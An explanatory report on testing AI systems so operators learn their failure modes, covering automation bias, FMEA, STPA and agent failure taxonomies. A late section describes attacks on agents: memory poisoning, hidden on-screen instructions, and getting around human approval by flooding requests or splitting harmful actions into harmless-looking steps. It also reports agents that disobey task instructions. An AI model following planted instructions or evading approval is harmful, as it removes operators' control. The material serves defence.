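# Testing AI systems so that operators understand how they fail

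## What operators need to know about how an AI system fails

Organisations test and evaluate a system to find out what it can do before people depend on it. A test collects data on the system under stated conditions, and an evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. A hospital might run a scan-reading program on 2,000 old scans and require it to find 95% of the tumours. The usual outcome is a decision to use the system or send it back. But operators can also learn from the same data where the system goes wrong, how often, what a wrong result looks like and what to do about it.

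An operator is anyone who uses or supervises an AI system in real work and can accept, check or override its output, such as a radiologist, a bank employee reading a loan summary that a language model wrote, or a ship's officer supervising an autopilot. Operators need to know the system's failure modes, which are the recognisable ways in which the system, or the system together with its operator, goes wrong.

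### A failure mode at sea

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and reported in its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) that the cable to the GPS antenna had separated 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed, and from then on nothing corrected the course for wind and current. The receiver displayed two short codes to mark the change. The autopilot had no check for the change, so it raised no alarm, and the main console kept drawing a detailed map with the ship in the wrong place. The NTSB called this a "silent" failure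 mode.

The officers could have caught the error by checking the ship's second, independent position receiver. Lookouts also reported lights that did not belong on the planned route, and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing. The NTSB found that the watch officers lacked knowledge of the primary receiver's dead-reckoning mode. The second officer had learned the equipment by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it under supervision in routine conditions, which gave him little practice with malfunctions.

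An operator's mental model is their picture of what a system does and when it fails. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes mental models in general as simplified representations that people use to take in new information and make predictions. The officers' mental model did not include the possibility that a GPS receiver could keep giving positions without satellites.

An operator's mental model should match the system's error boundary, which separates the inputs the system gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines this boundary as a function f(x, h(x)), which is true if the system's output h(x) for an input x is correct and false if it is not. The operator's mental model is another function, m(x′), which is true for the inputs on which the operator trusts the system. Here x′ stands for the features the operator can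 see, which may differ from those the system uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips medication when the electronic record doesn't show it. In one of the paper's examples, a program that predicts hospital readmission is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and right about everyone else. A doctor who thinks it errs for all young patients will override good advice, and one who has noticed no pattern will follow bad advice.

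### Trust and reliance

Operators over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong output and under-rely on it when they reject its correct output. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley made much the same distinction for automation, calling over-reliance *misuse* and neglect or underuse *disuse*. They defined *use* as voluntarily turning automation on or off, and *abuse* as designers or managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.

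The *Royal Majesty* is a case of misuse. Lee and See (2004) give an example of disuse in *Trust in Automation*, where some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) mentions power-plant operators who generally avoided the higher levels of automation because they "don't know what it is doing". So a gap in the mental model can lead to either misuse or disuse. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the real fault is. Suppose an alarm catches every real fault and also goes off in 1% of normal cases. If one case in 1,000 is a real fault, about ten in every eleven alarms are false, which would explain why operators stop responding.

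Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour that also depends on other things, such as whether the operator has time to switch the automation on. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. For example, a driver has calibrated trust if they let the car steer on a clear motorway but take the wheel in snow, where its cameras fail to detect the lane markings.

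One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on decision aids in hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers both omission and commission errors. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system gave no alert, as happened on the ship. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

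*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds that most definitions of complacency share three elements: an operator monitors an automated system, does so less often than a reasonable standard requires, and performance fails as a result. Gouraud and colleagues describe the first experiment to demonstrate complacency, in which volunteers who were not pilots worked on a simulated flight. They detected over 70% of engine faults when they monitored the engine status themselves. When automation monitored it and they had to manage steering and fuel by hand, they caught substantially fewer of the faults the automation missed. The drop did not appear when supervising the automation was their only task. Complacency in this experiment looks more like a decision about where to direct limited attention than like laziness, and an operator who knows which cases deserve a second look can direct it better.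 Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports a similar concern in offices, where bank leaders are starting to fear that inattentive staff will miss the mistakes of AI models that are right most of the time.

Operators who have only been watching an automated system are slower to notice that it has failed, and slower to decide whether and how to step in. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Gouraud and colleagues cite the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011. A red cockpit light had taken up the crew's attention, and none of them realised that the autopilot was off and the aircraft was gradually losing height.

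### When knowing a failure mode pays

In this invented example, an aid identifies vehicles in aerial images. The operator is an analyst who either accepts the aid's answer for each image or checks the image by hand. Testers run the aid on 1,000 images, and it is right on 900. In 100 of the 1,000 images, trees, walls or netting hide part of the vehicle, and the aid is right on only 60 of these. Cases that share a describable feature, such as a partly hidden vehicle, form a subgroup.

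Suppose that accepting a right answer earns 4 points and accepting a wrong one costs 16. Checking by hand earns 0, because the time it takes uses up the benefit of getting the answer right. (Bansal and colleagues paid participants in an experiment on this scale, in cents.) If the aid is right with probability p, accepting its answer earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16,

which is above zero only when p is above 0.8. Accepting is worthwhile, then, only where the aid is more than 80% accurate.

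| Images | Number | Right | Wrong | Points if the analyst accepts them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in clear view | 900 | 840 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Vehicle partly hidden | 100 | 60 | 40 | −400 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 2,000 |

An analyst who knows only that the aid is 90% accurate should accept everything, which earns an average of 2.0 points per image. One who also knows about the partly hidden vehicles can check those 100 by hand and accept the rest. This avoids the loss of 400 points and raises the average to 2.4.

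The analyst gains because the knowledge changes what they should do. If the aid had been right on 85 of the 100 partly hidden vehicles, it would still have been weaker there than elsewhere, but the analyst should still have accepted its answers and would have gained nothing by knowing about the weakness. The gain also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer lost only 4 points, the threshold for accepting would fall to 50%, and 60% accuracy would be good enough.

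A false belief about where the aid fails is worse than no belief. Suppose an analyst wrongly believes that the aid fails on red vehicles, when it does as well on them as on any others. If the analyst checks 100 clear images of red vehicles and accepts all the rest, they give up about 2.7 points on each image checked and end with an average of 1.7. An analyst who knew the whole error boundary would check exactly the 100 wrong answers and average 3.6. Most of the gap between 2.4 and 3.6 comes from the 60 errors on vehicles in clear view, for which nobody in the example has found a common feature.

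### Why an overall accuracy figure is not enough

Nobody can work out the checking rule from the 90% figure alone, because another aid could also be right on 900 of the 1,000 images but have its errors spread evenly over them. For that aid, no rule about which images to check would help, and the analyst should simply accept its answers.

The overall figure also depends on the mix of cases in the test. One test image in ten showed a partly hidden vehicle, but over woodland it might be four in ten. If the aid were as accurate as before on each kind of image, it would then be right 80% of the time, and an analyst who accepted every answer would average zero points per image. An analyst who checked only the partly hidden vehicles would still average 1.6. The overall figure from the test would therefore not apply over woodland, though the subgroup figures would, as long as the vehicles there resemble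 those in the test.

Lee and See call the missing quality *specificity*. Trust is specific when it varies with the function in use, or with changes in the situation that affect what the automation can do. An analyst who trusts the aid at 90% on every image is well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on the hundred images where calibration matters most. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) attributes the performance of human-AI teams to both the AI's accuracy and the human's ability to detect its errors and understand how it behaves.

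### Shared and justified understanding

Developers, testers and commanders (or managers in civilian work) need to share the analyst's understanding of where the system fails. Developers decide what to fix, testers decide what to measure, and commanders decide where to use the system and how many people to assign to it. A commander who has heard only "90%" may send the aid over woodland with too few analysts to check four images in ten, leaving them no time to act on what they know about its failures.

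Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, a paper for testers of US military systems, argue that each party involved with a system needs its own evidence. A developmental tester needs to understand the algorithm in more detail than an operator, who mainly needs to know what the system is for and when to expect it to work. The paper also warns that a system may be 93% accurate at a different task from the one the operator thinks it is doing, and no accuracy score would reveal this.

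Understanding is justified when the mental model is accurate and a sound argument connects it to test evidence. An analyst who distrusts the system on partly hidden vehicles because of a hunch is right only by luck. Evidence without an argument is not enough either. If all 1,000 test images date from summer, they support a claim about winter only if there is some reason to think that snow and bare trees make no difference. Razin and Alexander note that testers often cannot gather evidence for every scenario. For the remaining scenarios, they recommend assurance cases, which are structured sets of claims, evidence and arguments that connect the two. They also want testing to continue after release, because an AI system can change through updates and learning while conditions drift away from its training data. An analyst's belief that was justified for last year's version may no longer be justified.

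### Why better automation demands more training

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants with examples from the flight deck, concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a human to step in, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". A designer who automates whatever can be automated leaves the operator with the rest, typically monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Monitoring is hard because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over is hard because manual skill decays without use. Knowledge of how the process behaves also develops through practice and feedback, and people retrieve it well only if they use it often. Operators have to take over when something unusual is wrong, so they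 need more skill than average at that point.

An analyst who handles 200 images a day with the invented aid would see about twenty errors a day at 90% accuracy, and would probably soon notice that many of them involve partly hidden vehicles. At 99.9% accuracy, the analyst would see about one error every five days. That is too few to learn the pattern on the job, so someone has to teach it.

Bainbridge saw limits to the remedies. Making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so training has to include general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. Written procedures never cover everything, so Bainbridge found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to handle what the instructions leave out. The paper draws on earlier studies of skill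 and vigilance to explain what training would have to replace, but experiments would have to measure how well training replaces it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) revive the argument for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools. In their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they contend that current agent designs impede oversight and that long use of AI wears down the thinking skills oversight depends on. They write that users are told in guidelines and interfaces to review and double-check, but have virtually no means of doing so. The paper draws on research into earlier automation and newer reports from people who supervise agents.

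### The order of the work

Giving operators this knowledge takes several steps. Before testing, developers and testers list the failures they can foresee. They then search for failures in tests, including ones nobody listed, and judge how far the results hold in real use. Some failure patterns are easier to learn than others, so it helps to know which before writing a manual. Operators then learn about the failures from written descriptions and from training in which they encounter them. Aviation and air defence have experience in teaching operators about failures that others can draw on. Someone then has to measure whether the operators have understood. Once the system is in use, reports of new failures lead to corrections, both to the system and to what its operators believe about it. Rules and testing offices determine how much of this an organisation must do.

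## Listing possible failures before testing

Engineers can list many of a system's possible failures from its design, before testing begins. Testers then know what to look for. The list can also become a first draft of the operators' training material, if each entry describes what the failure looks like and how to respond.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system one function at a time and ask how each function could go wrong. The method dates from the 1940s, and engineers used it in military technology and the Apollo programme, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon note in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out seven steps:

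1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of a process.
2. List the failure modes of each function.
3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the controls that could detect the failure and score detection from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.
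7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

The multiplication only makes sense if a 10 for detection means the failure is hardest to detect, as it does on the scale used in *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023).

Suppose a safety team analyses the invented aerial-image aid before anyone has tested it. Three rows of its list might look like this:

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Action |
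|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the vehicle | Names the wrong type when trees, walls or netting hide part of it | Few training images show partly hidden vehicles | The analyst reports the wrong vehicle | The analyst can see that something covers the vehicle | Test these images separately; if accuracy is below 80%, have analysts check them by hand |
| Show how confident the aid is | Shows high confidence in a wrong answer | Nobody has compared the confidence figure with results | The analyst accepts an answer they would otherwise have checked | Nothing in a single image reveals it | Compare confidence with accuracy in tests; remove the figure if it misleads |
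| Warn about images the aid is not meant for | Answers a winter image without a warning | All training images date from summer, and the aid does not check for snow | The analyst relies on an accuracy figure that may not apply | The analyst can see snow but may not know that it matters | Add a warning; test winter images; tell analysts about the limit |

Each failure can put the wrong vehicle in a report, so the team might score severity at 7 in every row. If the team scores occurrence at 7, 5 and 4, and detection at 3, 9 and 6, the risk priority numbers are 147, 315 and 168. Misplaced confidence ranks highest because the analyst has almost no chance of noticing it.

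The detection column matters most to operators, but engineers often fill it in from the developer's point of view. In the sample rows that Rismani and colleagues give for an image generator, the usual control is that the product team monitors user feedback. This may help the team correct the system later, but it does not help the person looking at a faulty output. A list for operators has to record whether they could notice the failure at the time. Engineers also need evidence to write "the operator will notice", because they can easily assume too much, as Boeing did about pilots in its hazard analysis of the 737 MAX.

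### The trouble with the risk priority number

The standard criticism of the risk priority number is that it multiplies ranks as if they were quantities. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. A rare failure that could kill someone (10 × 2 × 3) and a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 3) both score 60.

Ranks also hide large differences in frequency. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses an occurrence scale from below 0.01% to above 5%. Its detection scale rates the chance that a failure goes unnoticed, from less than 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5. If the ends of these scales are ranks 1 and 10, going from the bottom to the top of both multiplies the risk priority number by only 100, while undetected failures become at least a million times as frequent (500 × 2,000).

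The scores are also subjective. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to predict them with machine learning, including one that used 1,532 recorded failures. Prediction could make scoring more consistent, but it would not fix the arithmetic, and a new system has no failure records of its own to use as training data. A simpler remedy is to deal with the most severe failures first, whatever their risk priority number, and to replace ranks with measured rates as test results come in. Once testers have measured the aid's accuracy on partly hidden vehicles, the team can calculate the loss from accepting those answers without using ranks.

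### Fault trees

FMEA works forward from a function to its effects, whereas a fault tree works back from an accident. Engineers write the accident at the top, the events that could directly cause it underneath, then the causes of those events, and so on. An AND gate joins events that must all happen to cause the event above them, and an OR gate joins events that can each cause it alone.

In a fault tree for the *Royal Majesty*, the grounding would sit above an AND gate, because it required both that the ship go off course and that nobody correct it. The failure to correct the course would sit above another AND gate, with three events under it: the autopilot raised no alarm, the officers did not check the second receiver, and the second officer did not act on the lookouts' reports. Preventing any one event under an AND gate prevents the event above it.

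Engineers can multiply the probabilities of events under an AND gate only if the events are independent. The aerial-image aid is wrong on 40% of partly hidden vehicles. Suppose an analyst who looks at the image misses 10% of the aid's errors overall. Multiplying the two rates gives an uncaught error on 4% of partly hidden vehicles. But the netting that caused the aid's errors also hides the vehicle from the analyst, so the events are not independent and the real figure is probably higher.

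A fault tree for a learned system also stops early, because engineers can write "the aid names the wrong vehicle" in one box but have no broken part to put in the box below. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) suggests working back from specific failures found during validation to their causes. Used this way, the method helps explain failures only after tests have found them.

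### Unsafe control actions and mistaken beliefs

A system can cause an accident even when its parts do what their designers intended. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver, for example, was designed to switch to dead reckoning when it lost its signal. Analysts can look for such accidents with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which they identify who or what controls each part of a system and how that control could fail. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method.

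Engineers first identify the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss. They then draw the control structure, which shows each controller (a person, a program or an organisation), the control actions it sends to whatever it controls, and the feedback it receives in return.

Next, the engineers ask when each control action would be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways: the controller does not give a command needed for safety, gives an unsafe command, gives a command too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Accepting an answer from the aerial-image aid is a control action. It is unsafe if the answer is wrong, and it may be unsafe if the answer is right but accepted too late, after the vehicle has moved on.

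Finally, the engineers write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. Many of these involve the controller's process model, which *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes as the controller's beliefs about what it controls, formed from feedback and other information. The Finnish research centre VTT notes that a human controller's process model is a mental model. An analyst who believes that the aid is equally accurate everywhere will accept too many wrong answers on partly hidden vehicles. The engineers would then ask what feedback could correct this belief, since experience will not correct it if nobody tells the analyst which accepted answers were wrong.

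Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried STPA on three learned systems: a Dutch program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian one that adjusts insulin doses automatically, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. In one loss scenario for the sepsis program, a doctor who does not understand the reason for an alarm orders the wrong laboratory test or makes the wrong diagnosis. The study also found that a system's role can change. If a hospital requires doctors to follow the alerts, the program in effect controls the doctors, even though its official role is to advise them.

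*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most advanced AI models. It adds a kind of loss scenario that STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than safeguards change. It then restates this kind of hazard as a constraint: safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy.

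### Trying both methods on one system

FMEA and STPA can find different failures in the same system. In a 2023 study, Rismani and colleagues applied both to an image generator at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the models in a product, and use by a filmmaker. They drew on interviews with eight developers, evaluators and managers and on workshops with 15 artists. Analyzing one stage with one method took 10 to 12 hours. FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes at the three stages, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions.

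Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, including words that particular social groups use. STPA also revealed problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might send its filtering rules too late for the product team to use them.

The two methods each gave 47 entries in total, but the researchers did not try to make the lists complete, so the equal totals do not show that the methods covered the system equally well. The predicted failures had not happened yet, so the researchers could not check them directly and instead compared their findings with published work. The study is stronger evidence that the methods can produce useful questions about AI than that they find most of its failures.

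Companies may also struggle to find time for this work. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies in 2022 and concluded that the two methods could give risk assessment a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

### Questioning each exchange between human and machine

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, concentrate on the points where information passes between an operator and an AI system. "Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier stage of a project. Their method has five steps:

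1. Draw an activity diagram with a separate lane for the human and for each machine.
2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of failure modes to each of these exchanges.
4. Rewrite the failures that apply in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure upstream to its causes and downstream to its effects.

The diagram builds on earlier work by LaMonica and colleagues. It gives the human and the machine separate loops in which each observes, orients, decides and acts, possibly at very different speeds. When one passes information to the other, it arrives at the receiver's "observe" stage. So even after the machine has decided on a recommendation, the human still has to observe it and make sense of it before deciding what to do.

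For each exchange, the engineers apply Parasuraman and Riley's categories of use, misuse, disuse and abuse to ask whether the human intends to use the output as the designer meant. They also ask six questions about the machine's behaviour, which the table below applies to the aerial-image aid.

| Property | Question | Possible failure of the aerial-image aid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output for a given mix of inputs? | It is right less often over woodland |
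| Bias | Do unacceptable outputs follow a persistent pattern? | Errors cluster on partly hidden vehicles |
| Variability | Does the same input keep producing the same output? | The same image gets a different answer the next day |
| Stability | How much does the output change after a small change in the input? | Cropping the image slightly changes the answer |
| Uncertainty | Does the system allow for uncertain inputs and report its own confidence? | A blurred image gets the same confidence as a sharp one |
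| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually near and just beyond the edge of the operating envelope? | Accuracy collapses in light snow |

The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. "Bias" here means any lasting pattern in the errors, not only unfairness to a group of people.

Larwood and colleagues use an invented air traffic control system as an example, inspired by a real incident in December 2023. In that incident, an aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land it sooner. In the invented system, an AI program recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into the landing sequence. The controller can accept the recommendation or use their own plan.

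The engineers examine the moment when the recommendation appears on the controller's screen. The recommended sequence may keep changing, or the controller may be unable to understand it or may take too long to do so. The engineers find two possible causes earlier in the process. The program may be working with data at the edge of its operating envelope, where its performance drops (a robustness failure), or small changes in its inputs may keep altering the sequence (a stability failure).

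A controller who cannot understand a recommendation in time gains nothing from it. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the program, which is disuse, or follow its recommendations without understanding them, which is misuse. Because the same fault can lead different operators to opposite mistakes, telling all of them to trust the program more, or less, would help only some of them.

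Each cause needs its own remedy. For the robustness failure, the paper suggests a safety margin around the conditions expected in use, or a warning near the edge of the envelope, although that edge may be hard to detect. A later stage can dampen an unstable output by ignoring small fluctuations. For misuse and disuse, the suggestions include training operators to calibrate their trust and monitoring for unusual patterns in what they accept.

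Larwood and colleagues do not claim that their six questions are exhaustive, and the example supports their caution. The failure they trace in most detail is that a human cannot understand the output in time, and none of the questions covers it. They offer no fixed procedure for tracing failures and do not compare their method with FMEA or STPA on a real project. Their method extends a list of machine faults with an account of what the operator may do next.

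### Failure lists for AI agents

An AI agent may exchange information with tools, a stored memory and other agents, so its engineers have many more exchanges to check for possible failures. They can start from published lists.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, released one such list in April 2025. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* describes the work as an FMEA of current agents and those the team expected in future. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team catalogued failures from its own attacks, had colleagues across the company review them, and interviewed outside practitioners. The list separates security failures, such as a leak of confidential data, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from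 older ones that matter more in agents, such as invented facts.

One case study covers memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets an agent to store a malicious instruction that it later recalls and carries out. A suggested defence is to require outside approval before the agent stores anything in memory.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built their list from failures that had already happened. From 150 records of systems in which several language-model agents work together, they identified 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The conference version reports agreement of 0.88 between annotators applying the list, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The accompanying dataset has more than 1,600 labelled records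 from seven software frameworks.

Other researchers have used this list on newer systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that its agent's most common failures were repeating steps without progress (15.7%), acting against its own stated reasoning (13.2%) and disobeying the task instructions (11.8%). In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), agents that could consult other models still often failed to check the result on a test of software repair. When something outside the agent decided when it should consult another model, ignoring the advice also became a prominent failure. A change meant to prevent one failure can therefore add another to the list.

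For operators of agents, the detection column is often the weakest. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without any clear error signal. As on the *Royal Majesty*, these failures are silent, so operators who wait for an error message will miss them. The study also found that language models differ in how they characteristically fail, so a list made for one model may need revision when developers switch to another.

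### What the lists leave out

A list of failures written before testing contains only those its writers could imagine. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that a year of attacks on deployed agents confirmed some of the company's 2025 predictions, contradicted others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. The failure that attackers exploited most consistently, getting around human approval, was already on the 2025 list. For example, attackers sent so many requests that people stopped reading them carefully, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless.

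The update added seven categories. In one, an attacker hides instructions in what an agent sees on a screen, for example in text too small for a human to read. The first list had no close equivalent, because agents that operate a screen had not yet moved from research into everyday products.

Lists based on observed failures have gaps too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three failures with the list by Cemri and colleagues. One failure, in which agents seeking agreement drifted to a midpoint, did not clearly match any entry. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) draws its more specialised list only from multi-round conversations that ended in a wrong answer, and describes the list as a diagnostic tool, not a guarantee.

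Learned systems make the problem worse because they have no design that engineers can inspect for possible errors. The drawings of a pump show a seal that can leak and a valve that can stick. The aerial-image aid consists largely of numbers that a computer adjusted during training, and no engineer assigned any of them a specific function that could fail. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to divide an image-generating model into components for FMEA or to draw it as a control structure, so they analysed the work around the model. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the most advanced models. Because developers cannot interpret the inner mechanisms, they mostly have to observe how a model responds to selected inputs, and some failure modes may emerge only after deployment.

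Before testing, a careful team could have listed errors on partly hidden vehicles as a possible failure of the aerial-image aid. For the aid's 60 errors on vehicles in clear view, the team could have written "names the wrong vehicle in a clear image", but an analyst could not use that entry to decide which images to check. If those 60 errors have a pattern, testers will have to find it with tests designed to uncover unlisted failures.

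## Searching for failures through tests

Tests can reveal an unlisted failure only if they include the conditions in which it happens. If every test image for the invented aerial-image aid shows a summer landscape, the results can't show what the aid does in snow. Testers therefore first decide which conditions to cover, then search within them for cases where the system fails.

### Covering the operating envelope

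Testers describe the operating envelope as a list of variables, such as season, light, terrain and how much of the vehicle is visible. They divide each variable into a few values, such as day and dusk for light, and sample test cases from the combinations.

A system usually has far too many combinations of input values to test them all. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) gives the example of a process-control system with 20 sensors, each with 10 possible values. Testing all 10²⁰ combinations at a thousand per second would take about three billion years.

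Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Three variables with two values each have eight full combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Vehicle | Season | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In clear view | Summer | Day |
| 2 | In clear view | Winter | Dusk |
| 3 | Partly hidden | Summer | Dusk |
| 4 | Partly hidden | Winter | Day |

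Any two values from different columns appear together in one of the rows. For the 20 sensors, 180 tests are enough to cover every pair. But tests that cover every pair can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. For example, none of the four tests above shows a partly hidden vehicle in winter at dusk.

The method relies on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures involve only a few interacting factors. Kuhn and colleagues report some support for this from ordinary software. In a NASA database application, 67% of failures were triggered by a single value and 93% by no more than two. But in a module of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry, tests of all pairs detected only 53% of the realistic faults that researchers had planted across 41 versions. Detecting all of them required combinations of up to five values. Covering larger combinations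 takes many more tests. A system with 20 variables of five values each needs 444 tests to cover every combination of three values and 3,019 to cover every combination of four.

Learned systems may fit the assumption less well. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about photographs. They degraded the photograph, the wording of the question, or both, in 400 combinations of type and strength. Two of the models, from the Qwen family, answered many questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes, but got 26–29% of those questions wrong under at least one combination. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" with either a slight blur or a few garbled characters alone, but answered "brown" with both.

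A set of 25 tests that covered every pair of settings found 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. When Wan and Wang instead chose 25 tests based on where other models had failed, they found about 80%. The models were small, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones, but the comparison suggests that testers can find more failures by using records of past failures than by covering the settings evenly.

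One test per combination is also too few for a system that fails only some of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) criticises methods that divide up the operating envelope for ignoring the statistical nature of AI. The aerial-image aid is right on 60% of partly hidden vehicles, so it would probably pass a single test of that condition.

Test data should also match the mix of conditions expected in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for both properties: completeness, meaning that the data cover the combinations, and representativeness, meaning that they follow the expected distribution. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure representativeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

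D = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the share of cases that should have condition x, and Q(x) is the share in the test data. The divergence is zero when the two match perfectly. In the test of the aerial-image aid, 10% of the images showed partly hidden vehicles, but over woodland the share might be 40%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is then 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Stefani and colleagues would rate this match as poor, although they offer their thresholds as guidance, not regulatory limits.

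Testers cannot list every condition an AI system will meet. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Air Force, says that deployed models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can alter their output. Testers therefore have to concentrate on the areas where failures are likely.

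### Finding what errors have in common

Testers who have a set of errors can look for features that the errors share. In subgroup discovery, a program represents each test case as a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. It groups errors whose numbers are close, and a person or a language model describes each group in words. Some groups will have no useful description, because the program may treat cases as similar for reasons that no analyst can see.

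Suppose this procedure puts 24 of the aid's 60 unexplained errors in one group, and a tester notices that all 24 vehicles cast long shadows. The tester can't yet advise analysts to check such images, because the group contains only errors. The tester must first count all the clear images with long shadows, including those the aid got right. If there are 60, the aid is right on 36 of them, or 60%, and analysts should check these images by hand. If there are 240, it is right on 90%, and analysts should keep accepting its answers. The tester also needs to repeat the count on new images, since anyone who examines enough groups of errors will find some that share a feature by chance.

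*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of retest to search for failures of AI agents. When an agent fails a task, a language model writes an explanation of the mistake, what triggered it and how to correct it. The model then builds "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject or file format. If the agent failed to save a report after analysing a spreadsheet, a sibling task might be to query a database and save the result. The same agent attempts the siblings, and another model judges whether the mistake recurs. Finally, the program groups failures with similar causes and describes each group. A description must fit every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it.

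The researchers retested 119 explanations in this way. 48 never recurred in any sibling task, and only 20 had three or more siblings and recurred in at least two-thirds of them. The others recurred less often or had too few siblings to judge. A plausible explanation of one failure is therefore weak evidence of a pattern, and operators who learn such explanations as rules may watch for the wrong thing.

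Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and produced 536 descriptions of them. One describes agents that keep planning a necessary action but never take it, and finish without creating anything. On average, two human annotators judged 90% of the descriptions they saw to be correct and rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones. The descriptions are fairly accurate, but 536 are too many for an operator to learn, and each covers little more than two failures on average.

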